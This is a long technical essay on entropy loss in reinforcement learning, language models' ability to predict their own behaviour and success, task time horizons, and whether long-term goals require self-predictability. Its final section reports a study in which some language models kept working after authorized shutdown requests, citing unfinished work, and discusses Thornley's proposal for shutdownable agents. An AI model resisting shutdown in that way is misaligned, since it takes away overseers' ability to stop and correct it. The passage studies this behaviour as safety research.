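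When Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, 87% of its most uncertain positions were the same at the end as at the start. The tokens that had been most uncertain tended to become even more uncertain. Cui and colleagues found a different pattern, probably because they used a different algorithm. Both algorithms limit how far a single update can change a token's probability, but Wang's allowed larger increases, which makes it easier for rare tokens to become common.

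The researchers then updated the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 66.6 to 70.7. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% of tokens, the results were much worse.

Tool-using agents can lose entropy too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps, after which it had largely stopped exploring. This was a single run, and entropy rose sharply in another version from the same project. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes both failures in reasoning models and notes that too much entropy obscures the learning signal. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise or lower entropy, and developers have to adjust the algorithm to keep it in a useful range.

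### Narrowing in a task with one step

Suppose a model answers a question by choosing one of three complete answers, A, B or C. The base model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A and B are equally good and earn a reward of 1, while C earns 0. The task ends after this choice, so the model has no later actions to predict.

Developers often train a model to maximize its average reward minus $b$ times the KL divergence from the base model. If $p(a)$ is the base model's probability for answer $a$ and $r(a)$ is the reward, the best policy is

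$$\pi^*(a) \;\propto\; p(a)\,e^{r(a)/b}$$

This is the same exponential form that Karwowski and Douglas use, with $b$ as a temperature. When $b$ is 0.3, the formula multiplies the weights of A and B by 28 and leaves C's unchanged. C's probability falls almost to zero, and the entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.02 bits. The ratio of A to B stays 5 to 3 because neither is better than the other.

Human raters might not treat A and B equally. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, they systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence that raters favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. To represent this bias, we can add $0.3\ln p(a)$ to each reward, which puts A about 0.15 points ahead of B. The formula then gives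 A 73% and B 26%. Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, since a reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would learn the bias too.

The training algorithm can also favour A, even if the rewards are exactly equal and there is no KL penalty. A policy-gradient algorithm samples answers and raises the scores of those that did better than average. The model writes A more often than B, so A gets more of these increases. In the simplest version, each answer's score changes in proportion to

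$$\pi(a)\,\bigl[r(a)-\bar r\,\bigr]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy. At the start, A's score rises five units for every three that B's rises. By the time C's probability is down to 1%, A has 78% and B only 21%.

| | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 bits |
| Best policy with a KL penalty | 62% | 37% | 0.9% | 1.02 bits |
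| The same, with typicality bias | 73% | 26% | 0.4% | 0.87 bits |
| Policy gradient, when C reaches 1% | 78% | 21% | 1% | 0.82 bits |

Cui and colleagues explain the loss of entropy in a similar way. Entropy falls when the answers that earn above-average rewards are mostly the ones the model already favours, which is usual for a model that has learned a lot before reinforcement learning. If C were the only good answer, training would increase the entropy at first. Doubling C's odds would raise it from 1.49 to 1.55 bits. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that tokens with better-than-average rewards cause most of the narrowing, and that the amount of narrowing also depends on the limits on each update, the reuse of older samples and the variety of the training problems.

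Some narrowing happens before reinforcement learning starts. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of story writing at successive stages of one openly documented training pipeline. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training reduced it further to 2.17, so supervised fine-tuning accounted for about 90% of the total reduction. In a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, however, preference training had the larger effect. Supervised fine-tuning gives no reward for reaching a distant goal, and it may narrow outputs because its demonstrations vary less than web text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning can also increase variety if the model starts out less varied than the target text.

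Post-training may largely select a narrow kind of writing that the base model could already produce. To test this, Yang and colleagues had a base model write answers and let a smaller assistant model supply a word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came near the beginning. A few words typical of an assistant were enough to lower the base model's branching factor, meaning that its continuation became much more predictable.

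Li and colleagues could reply that these explanations don't account for why the rewards and demonstrations are the way they are. People might reward familiar openings because answers that begin that way turn out well more often, or the demonstrations might be uniform because their writers needed an outline. The one-step example does not rule this out, but it shows that a loss of variety alone is not evidence of planning.

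### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If long-term goals require self-predictability, the pressure to narrow should increase with the length of the task, at least where every step has to be right. To open a longer combination lock with the same chance of success, the agent had to make fewer errors per digit. A KL penalty has the opposite effect. The best policy's gain in reward must at least cover its penalty, so

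$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,p) \;\le\; \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{b}$$

for the whole answer, however long it is. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $b$ at 0.3, the limit is 4.8 bits. The model could use up to 0.48 bits per token on a 10-token answer, but less than 0.01 on a 500-token one. A researcher could train copies of one base model on short and long versions of the same task and compare their entropy at matching steps. The copies would need the same rewards and training settings, because many recent methods drop the KL penalty.

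The evidence on length is indirect and mixed. Yang and colleagues compared models that write long chains of reasoning with models that answer more directly, and found that the reasoning models had a lower branching factor at every position. This fits the requirement, but the reasoning models had been trained to imitate another reasoning model and may have copied its output patterns. Wang and colleagues found that training only on forking tokens kept entropy higher and produced longer answers. The 32-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from 5,849 to 7,227 tokens, and its accuracy improved. The task did not set the length of these answers, so the result does not show what would happen if the task required more steps.

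If goal-directed agents must be predictable to themselves, their outputs should also narrow mostly at steps that later steps have to match. The low-entropy word endings and code fragments partly fit this prediction, since few continuations are possible after half a word. But the language limits those continuations whatever goal the model has. The anchor spans are a better candidate for an effect of self-predictability, although a comparison of Python and JavaScript doesn't need to open with the same sentence in every answer.

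A more decisive experiment could build on the example of the agent that had to reuse a database column name and needed a fixed habit only if it couldn't look the name up. A researcher could train two copies of a model on such a project and let only one of them read its earlier work. If agents narrow their outputs to coordinate with their later selves, the copy without access should settle on fixed names, while both copies should still vary in details that nothing else depends on. Typicality bias and the ordinary drift of policy gradients would instead narrow the outputs of both copies, including in those details.

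Changing the prompt can restore some variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings of the answers became more varied. Among answers that expressed one clear idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test the quality of the answers.

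Verbalized Sampling asks a model to write several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and give a probability for each, then draws one at random. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked no better than just asking for many answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 77.6% of the possibilities using the original Verbalized Sampling prompt and 92.8% using a prompt that only asked for many answers.

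Other methods change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many different valid outputs, and DivPO, which selects good but rare answers for preference training. Yang and colleagues found that repeating preference training on the model's own new answers preserved some of the variety that a single round removed.

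Variety in one-line metaphors and short lists does not show whether a model can vary freely and still write a coherent long document. The mathematics results are more relevant, because a long solution has to stay consistent to reach the right answer, and the methods that preserved entropy improved the scores. A test on reports or large programs would have to vary the training method, check that the model's outlines differed between runs, and then count contradictions, missing parts and unfinished work. If these problems increased with the variety of the outlines even when the model could reread everything it had written, that would support Li and colleagues. If they stayed at the same level, anchor spans would look more like a product of current training than something a long answer needs.

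## Self-prediction and performance on long tasks in current models

Post-training makes a model's text easier to predict, but the model itself may not be able to make the prediction. Researchers have tested this by asking models what they would do, then running them and comparing the predictions with what they did. Models can predict their own one-word answers to some extent. They are much worse at predicting what they will do on longer tasks, yet they complete many of those tasks.

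### Forecasting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might have to predict the second letter of the answer it would give if asked for the next animal in a list. The models had to make these predictions without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave them the actual prompts in separate conversations and compared the answers with the predictions.

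At first, the models did about as well as a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then trained them on 30,000 questions about their own behaviour, with the correct answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on kinds of prompt not included in the training rose from 33% to 49%. After training, it beat the baseline for some properties of its answers but not for others, such as the third word.

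An outsider could also learn a model's habits from so many examples, so the researchers trained a second model on the same examples and compared its predictions with the first model's. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Extra examples did not close the gap. Binder and colleagues conclude that the models had access to information about themselves that the examples did not contain.

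The results held when the researchers resampled the prompts so that the answers before and after training had similar entropy. This tested whether training had simply made the models' answers less varied and so easier to forecast. In another test, they changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it any questions about itself. Where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new answers 35% of the time and the old ones 22% of the time.

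The forecasts also reflected how likely the model was to give each answer. A model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should give a 70% probability to "a" as the second letter. For lists of animals, training reduced the average error in Llama's forecast probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Cross-prediction, in which one model forecasts another, still had an average error of 21.3 points. The training examples showed only the most likely answer to each prompt, so the model could not have learned these odds from them. This is policy knowledge on a small scale, like the coin-tosser's.

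On longer texts, the models could not beat the baseline when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then extracts the property it was asked about. This might be possible for one word but not for a whole story. A model that can reason in writing could draft the story first, but its forecast would then take as long as the work itself, as the slow planner's did.

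Models were also no better than other models at predicting whether they themselves would give way to pressure. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama.

Other work suggests that a model's self-knowledge is divided by domain. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that can describe or predict a behaviour they have learned without being trained to describe it. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest version of a common add-on to a network's weights, was enough to produce this ability. The ability was specific to a domain, and different tasks had independent representations. An agent with this kind of self-knowledge might be right about one of its habits but know nothing useful about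 how it would act in the rest of its plan.

### Forecasting success

An agent deciding whether to take on a task may only need to know whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. All the models overestimated how often they would succeed.

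An overconfident model can still correctly rank tasks by how likely it is to solve them. A standard measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a task the model can solve received a higher forecast than one it cannot. Most of the models scored above 0.5, the level expected by chance, but newer and more capable models did not generally score higher. The Claude models were an exception, as the more capable ones tended to rank tasks better and to be less overconfident.

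A second experiment tested whether models could put such forecasts to use. Each model received a series of nine contracts, which it could accept or decline. It gained $1 if it accepted a contract and solved the task, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. If it accepts a share $t$ of the tasks it can solve and a share $f$ of those it cannot, its average profit per contract in dollars is

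$$\frac{t-f}{2}$$

A model that accepts every task earns nothing, no matter how well it ranks them. A model that accepts 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the others earns 15 cents per contract, and a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned from its losses to accept only about half of the offers. Its profit rose, although it got no better at ranking the tasks. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and earned about nothing. Barkan and colleagues found the same pattern as Sonnet's in other models whose profits rose. These models already had most of their ability to tell tasks apart, and becoming more cautious let them profit from it. Their decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the poor decisions came mainly from the forecasts.

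Longer tasks give an agent more chances to revise its forecast. In the third experiment, ten models worked on real software problems with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success after finishing than after the first step. Models that reasoned before acting did not make better forecasts than those that didn't.

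Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, repeated the exercise with newer models and harder problems, which required an average of 107 lines of changes across about four files. The forecaster was a separate agent, built on the same model as the working agent, that could read the code but not run it. A forecaster used during the work saw everything the working agent had done so far, while one used afterwards saw only the finished changes.

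| | Actual success | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The forecasters lost confidence as they watched the work, whereas the Sonnet models in the earlier study had gained it. The earlier models were judging their own progress, which may explain part of the difference, although the models and tasks differed too. The forecasters' confidence fell almost as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed, so the drop did little to distinguish the two. At the three-quarters point, Claude's forecast was below its true success rate, yet its AUROC was only 0.52.

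Forecasts made before any work began ranked the tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, but with only 100 tasks the differences were not statistically significant. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs made it less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the forecasts for good and bad solutions equally, so scaling down the original forecasts would have worked better.

Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro gave itself an average 99% chance of success. Its forecasts barely distinguished easy tasks from hard ones, but it still solved 22 of the 100 problems. An agent therefore doesn't need to predict its outcomes accurately to succeed on tasks of this size. The experiment provides less evidence about action predictability, because the forecaster did not have to name the steps the working agent would take.

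### Plans that an observer can read

A network may contain information about its later actions that it cannot report when asked. In their Sokoban experiments, Chung and colleagues compared MuZero, whose plan made its next moves much easier to predict, with agents that have no explicit plan. One of these, DRC, behaves as if it plans, for example by playing better when it has more time to compute. Another, IMPALA, shows no sign of planning.

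Access to either agent's activations helped a predictor moderately. The activations might contain a plan, or they might just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The second explanation is more natural for IMPALA, so finding information about future actions in a network's activations does not prove that the network planned them. The same caution applies to the classifiers that Li and colleagues used to read upcoming tokens from Llama 2's activations.

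An observer can also forecast an agent's actions by running a copy of the agent in a learned model of the environment. When the researchers made this model less accurate, forecasts based on the agent's own plan degraded less than those based on the simulation. An explicit plan thus gives an observer information that knowledge of the policy alone does not. A language model's written plan might also help an observer forecast its actions, provided that the model follows the plan.

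### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer. They call this share, the variance divided by the sum of variance and squared bias, "error-incoherence". If long tasks require self-predictability, one might expect agents to become more consistent as tasks get longer, but this result appears to show the opposite.

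The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and Qwen3. The questions that took more reasoning were also harder, so they split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was still more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. They found a similar pattern in programming tasks when they compared attempts with few and many actions.

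The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that this still does not show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support more of them. Suppose that 60% of both the short and the long attempts are correct. The other short attempts all give the same wrong answer, and the other long ones are split equally between two wrong answers. With squared error as the measure, this gives:

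| | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attempts | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Long attempts | 0.24 | 0.56 | 70% |

The longer attempts are no worse, and the difference comes from the question.

The paper's own results on reasoning budgets support this caution. When the researchers let the models reason for longer, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Attempts that happened to run long were less consistent, but that finding is a correlation, while this one comes from changing the budget. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives models more chances to backtrack and correct mistakes.

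Averaging several attempts reduced variance even more reliably. With $E$ attempts, the variance fell to about $1/E$ of its original value and the bias stayed the same. In the example above, averaging four long attempts would reduce error-incoherence from 70% to 37%. The averaged result is more predictable, though the individual attempts are not. But as the paper notes, an agent acting in the world usually cannot go back and try the same step several times.

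In a more controlled toy experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the models followed their own predictions, error-incoherence rose with each step. Larger models had less error overall, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. They seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. This fits Li and colleagues' concern about randomness over many steps, although the models were trained to imitate the algorithm, not to reach the minimum.

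The measure's implications for goals are more doubtful. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, another forum post, objects that a model with almost no error can score as highly incoherent, while a rock, which always does the same thing, is perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that high incoherence would still be reassuring, because any unintended goal would not stay the same between instances or over time. His claim goes beyond the main experiments, which measured how much answers to questions and results on coding tests varied. The measure also doesn't show whether a model can predict itself, since a model could vary a lot between runs and still know how likely each result was, or make the same mistake every time without foreseeing it.

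### Mistakes that breed mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's errors make further errors more likely, as Li and colleagues expected. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 with no mistakes.

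Accuracy also fell from one turn to the next, possibly because the conversation was getting longer. To test this, the researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves and varied how many of the totals were wrong. At turn 100, models were less accurate the more errors the conversation contained. Very large models stayed accurate in long conversations when the earlier answers were right, but errors still lowered their accuracy. Because the researchers changed only the history, they could conclude that the errors caused the lower accuracy, an effect they call self-conditioning.

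The earlier errors work a little like a false self-model. The conversation shows an assistant that often makes mistakes in addition, and the model continues to make them. Its behaviour becomes more consistent with its past but also worse, so being predictable from past behaviour is useful to an agent only if that behaviour was good enough to continue.

Earlier errors did not affect versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models focus on the task instead of continuing the text, or that removing their reasoning from earlier turns may have reduced the influence of those turns. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason. Asking those models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

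This task, like copying digits from a screen, does not require action predictability. The model cannot know in turn 1 what total it will report in turn 50, but it only has to add each number correctly when it arrives.

### Starting again from notes

When a task doesn't fit in the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once, a new instance has to continue with only the notes and files that the previous one left. This is the note-reader's situation. The results on self-conditioning suggest that the new instance has an advantage, because it doesn't see the old mistakes unless they are in the notes.

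A new instance needs only the previous total to continue the running total. But if that number is wrong, every later total will be wrong too, even if the new instance makes no mistakes. Sinha and colleagues therefore measure both step accuracy, which is whether the model updated the previous total correctly, and task accuracy, which is whether it has avoided mistakes from the beginning. A new instance that starts from a wrong total could have perfect step accuracy and still give its user a useless result.

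Most projects need longer notes. An instance that takes over a half-finished program needs information about what still fails and which approaches did not work, and it can recover only some of this from the files and tests. The old instance therefore has to judge what its successor will be unable to find out, though it does not have to predict what its successor will do.

### What a time horizon measures

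Small improvements in reliability can make much longer tasks possible. If a model completes each step correctly with probability $p$, and any error is fatal, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $p$ at 99%, the model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22. With $p$ at 99.9%, it can complete about ten times as many steps with the same chances of success. When Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and let them reason, GPT-5 could add more than 2,100 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps.

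METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the most that METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

Two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ in how predictable their results are. Suppose both complete half of all six-hour tasks, but the first succeeds in half of its attempts at every task, while the second always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the rest. A second attempt at each task would raise the first agent's success rate to 75% but would not help the second. The second agent could also learn to forecast its results perfectly, while the first would still have 1 bit of uncertainty about each attempt, however well it knew itself.

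The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has the same ambiguity. If every step carries the same risk, as in the formula, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon. But a gap can arise without randomness. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of task, and the agent always completes tasks of the first kind that take up to one hour, tasks of the second kind that take up to two, and so on up to ten, and always fails longer ones. It then completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 50% of six-hour tasks, although every run of the same task ends the same way. Telling the two cases apart requires running the same tasks many times.

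### Giving an agent more foresight

None of the experiments above varies how well an agent predicts itself, holds its ability fixed, and measures its success on long tasks. Such an experiment could start from the training that Binder and colleagues used. One copy of a model would train to predict its own behaviour, and another would train to predict a different model's. If the two copies were then equally good at short tasks and equally random, any difference in their success on long tasks would be evidence about the effect of self-prediction.

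Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, did something similar for knowledge of the environment. They gave nine models that can interpret images a simulator for trying out actions before taking them, and compared each model's results with and without it. The tasks included Sokoban, moving through rooms and controlling a robot arm. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were correct.

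Most models other than the GPT-5 models did worse on average when the simulator was available. Some used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and those that used it often asked the wrong question or misread the result. Larger GPT models used it less often than smaller ones. The simulator forecast the environment, not the agent's own later choices, so these results do not directly test Li and colleagues' claim. But an agent could also fail to use a good forecast of its own behavior, just as the models that could tell easy contracts from hard ones still accepted nearly all of them.

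## Which goals and behaviours the requirement would rule out

If agents with long-term goals must be predictable to themselves, then some agents are impossible, or at least training can't produce them. Li and colleagues' conclusion can mean that a trained model imitates fewer characters than its base model could (the *imitation claim*), that training can produce only some of the agents that are possible in principle (the *training claim*), or that there are goals no competent agent could have (the *goal claim*).

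RLHF did lasting damage to the prediction of other people's text, which supports the imitation claim. Classifiers that read a base model's activations also predicted the RLHF model's upcoming text better than classifiers that read the RLHF model's activations predicted the base model's text. Li and colleagues suggest that the RLHF model may hold only part of the base model's information, although RLHF text is easier for any predictor. If the imitation claim is right, developers lose a good simulator of human writers when they train an assistant, unless they keep the base model. The claim does not imply that the assistant has lost its harmful characters in particular.

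The limited size of a network already rules out most possible behaviours, whether or not agents must be predictable to themselves. Suppose an agent answers yes or no after seeing 100 yes-or-no observations. There are $2^{100}$ possible histories, and so $2^{2^{100}}$ possible rules for answering. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has only 2 to the power 16 trillion possible settings, so it can follow almost none of these rules. The self-predictability requirement matters here only if it excludes agents that training could otherwise produce.

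### Goals that a predictable agent can have

One competent agent that has a particular goal and can predict itself is enough to refute the goal claim for that goal. In a finite Markov decision process whose state the agent can always see, the Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions, so the agent can pick one of the best actions in each state and always take it. Every reward function therefore has a deterministic optimal policy, however distant the reward, and requiring low action entropy excludes none of these goals.

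A machine with some memory can meet some goals about proportions without randomness. Suppose it should take action A on 30% of its steps. If it has only one state and no memory, a fixed rule makes it take A always or never. With a ten-position clock, which needs 3.3 bits of memory, it can take A on the first three steps of every ten. A machine that instead takes A with a probability of 30% on each step takes it exactly three times in only 27% of ten-step runs. Similarly, a guard who has to visit every room can go round in a fixed order.

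Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which tasks a designer can convey through rewards that depend only on the present step. They found that no such reward can convey "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then north and east are both optimal in every square, so a route that mixes them is optimal too. Yet few tasks make an agent more predictable, since it knows all its later steps once it has taken the first.

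The reward can't depend on the past. Suppose an agent passes two shops and should buy bread in exactly one of them. If the reward depends only on the current shop and whether the agent buys, any reward that makes it optimal to buy only in the first shop and equally optimal to buy only in the second also makes buying twice and buying nothing optimal. Including the bread already in the bag as part of the state solves the problem.

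Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the policies in a set differed more from one another. Part of the limit comes from expressing reward as a single number. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), several rewards together can characterize any set of deterministic policies. These results also support the training claim without relying on self-prediction, because a designer may be unable to specify a task that an agent with a memory could carry out.

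Random behaviour is also hard to specify. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a Markovian reward amounts to a list of allowed actions for each state, and that every policy that keeps to the list is optimal. No such reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if that policy is optimal, so is always playing rock.

Other goals give an agent a reason to be unpredictable. A parent with one sweet and two children may not mind which child gets it but want each to have an equal chance. (The economist Mark Machina used a similar example in 1989.) The parent can toss a coin and give the sweet to one child on heads and the other on tails. This rule is deterministic if the coin is part of the environment, and the parent could be rewarded for following it. But the toss is fair only if the parent can't know beforehand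 which child will get the sweet.

A secret list of random moves works in matching pennies, but an AI system may not be able to rely on one, since an opponent with a copy of its network and files could read the list. The system would then need fresh randomness for each move, as the absent-minded driver did at each exit.

| Goal | Does the agent need randomness? | Can it know its actions in advance? |
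|---|---|---|
| Reward in a fully observed process | No | As far as it can predict its environment |
| Coverage or a fixed proportion | No, with a clock or a record | Yes |
| Beating an opponent who models it | Yes | Yes, if it can keep a list secret |
| A fair lottery | Yes, once | Only after the draw |
| Doing well despite a failing memory | Sometimes | Not when it needs randomness |

The claim about goals therefore depends on what "predictable" means. If the agent only needs to know its policy, every goal in the table remains possible. If it has to know its actions in advance, the requirement rules out a fair lottery and any goal that requires responding to unpredictable news, such as keeping the boat on its line. None of these goals is especially dangerous, so ruling them out would make AI systems less useful without making them much safer.

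If wanting a particular sequence of movements counts as a goal, then any limit on behaviour rules out at least one goal. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses Rohin Shah's argument that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. A creature twitching on the ground, for example, might want exactly those twitches in that order.

Grace replies that a pressure can matter without making any behaviour impossible, by making some more common than others. In her example, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. It then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings, so it pays $6 for less access than it had for $5. These choices are consistent with some utility function, but if the assistant wants better access and more money, it has a reason to change. Self-predictability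 might work the same way, leaving ordinary goals possible but favouring some ways of pursuing them.

### How much of itself an agent can model

An agent's self-model takes up memory, which may be limited. In a small world with 10 states and 4 actions, the number of deterministic policies is

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576 = 2^{20}$$

so it takes 20 bits to say which one the agent follows. A 12-bit self-model can distinguish only 4,096 policies, or one in 256.

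If training could produce only agents whose self-models are exactly right, whether it could produce one that achieves a given goal would depend partly on how many policies achieve that goal. If only one action is right in each state, only one policy achieves the goal, and a random selection of 4,096 policies has a 0.4% chance of containing it. If two actions are right in each state, 1,024 policies achieve the goal, and the selection has a 98% chance of containing at least one of them. The limit is therefore much more likely to rule out success at tasks like the combination lock than at tasks like the walk across town.

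A real self-model would probably cover policies with short descriptions, such as "always take the shortest road", rather than a random selection of policies. A small self-model thus favours compressible behaviour, which both harmful and harmless goals can produce. For example, a delivery robot and a getaway car could both follow the shortest-road rule.

The agent can also work around the limit. With 12 bits, it can record its exact action in six of the ten states, which is enough if it can avoid the other four. It can keep notes about its habits. Or it can use its own policy as the self-model, by imagining a situation and working out what it would do there. This needs little extra memory but takes time, as it did for the slow planner. The 12-bit example therefore shows the direction of the pressure, but not how strong it would be in a large network.

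### Training an agent to be predictable

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, built a similar limit into the training objective. Their agent tries to earn as much reward as possible while using a limited amount of new information from its observations. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each observation $s$ into a compact representation $z$. Another part predicts the next representation from the current one and the action, and the policy chooses its actions from $z$ alone. At each step, the agent receives

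$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \kappa \log_2 \frac{\phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})}{m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)}$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $\phi$ is the probability from the encoder, $m$ is the probability that the model predicted, and $\kappa$ is the price per bit. If the encoder gives a representation 80% and the model had predicted 10%, the agent pays for 3 bits. If the model had also predicted 80%, the agent pays nothing.

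The agent can reduce this penalty by learning to predict better or by staying in situations it already predicts well. Because its actions depend only on the representation, forecasting the representation also helps it forecast its actions.

On a simulated walking task with 0.3 bits per observation, the method earned a return of 3,562. A version with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, earned 1,978, and methods that compressed each observation separately earned about 530. When observations were missing at random, the agent could continue from its own predictions and lost less reward than the alternatives.

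The researchers also trained agents to drive as fast as possible without hitting other cars. Agents with a tighter limit overtook less often and left more room in front. They used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and could avoid this by staying more than 30 metres behind. To see why they overtook less, suppose overtaking earns 5 points and requires 12 bits of information about the other cars. If the agent loses 0.2 points for each bit it uses, it loses 2.4 points by overtaking, which is less than it earns, so it should overtake. At 0.5 points per bit it would lose 6, so it should stay behind.

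All the drivers had the same goal, but the penalty for using information changed how they pursued it. The penalty would interfere more with a goal that consists of reacting quickly, such as winning a race through traffic.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that a policy of this kind loses little if it has to act without looking. If $C$ is the information that the agent uses per episode and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, acting blind costs at most

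$$R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$$

on average. With $C$ at 0.02, this is 10% of $R_{\max}$, but with $C$ at 2 the guarantee is empty. The small loss also has a price, because policies that use few bits often earn less on the task they trained on. Eysenbach and colleagues think this conflict is probably unavoidable.

Maximum-entropy training also made agents more robust, although it rewards random actions. An agent can therefore gain robustness by becoming more random or by relying on less information. Neither result shows that ordinary training, which doesn't penalize the use of information, pushes agents towards self-predictability.

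### Agents that choose at random how long to run

One safety proposal deliberately makes an agent unpredictable in a single respect. It addresses the worry that a capable agent might resist shutdown to gain more time to pursue its goal. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into records of software tasks and tested how seven language models responded. The models could check whether a request was authorized. None complied in every scenario, and an open model, Qwen 3.8 27B, resisted in up to 11.7% of cases on one set of tasks. Some models verified the request and still carried on, citing unfinished work.

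Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. On his definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins in a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect 4 or 5 coins in a long run. It should always choose the long run with 5 coins over the one with 4, but choose at random between the short run and either long run.

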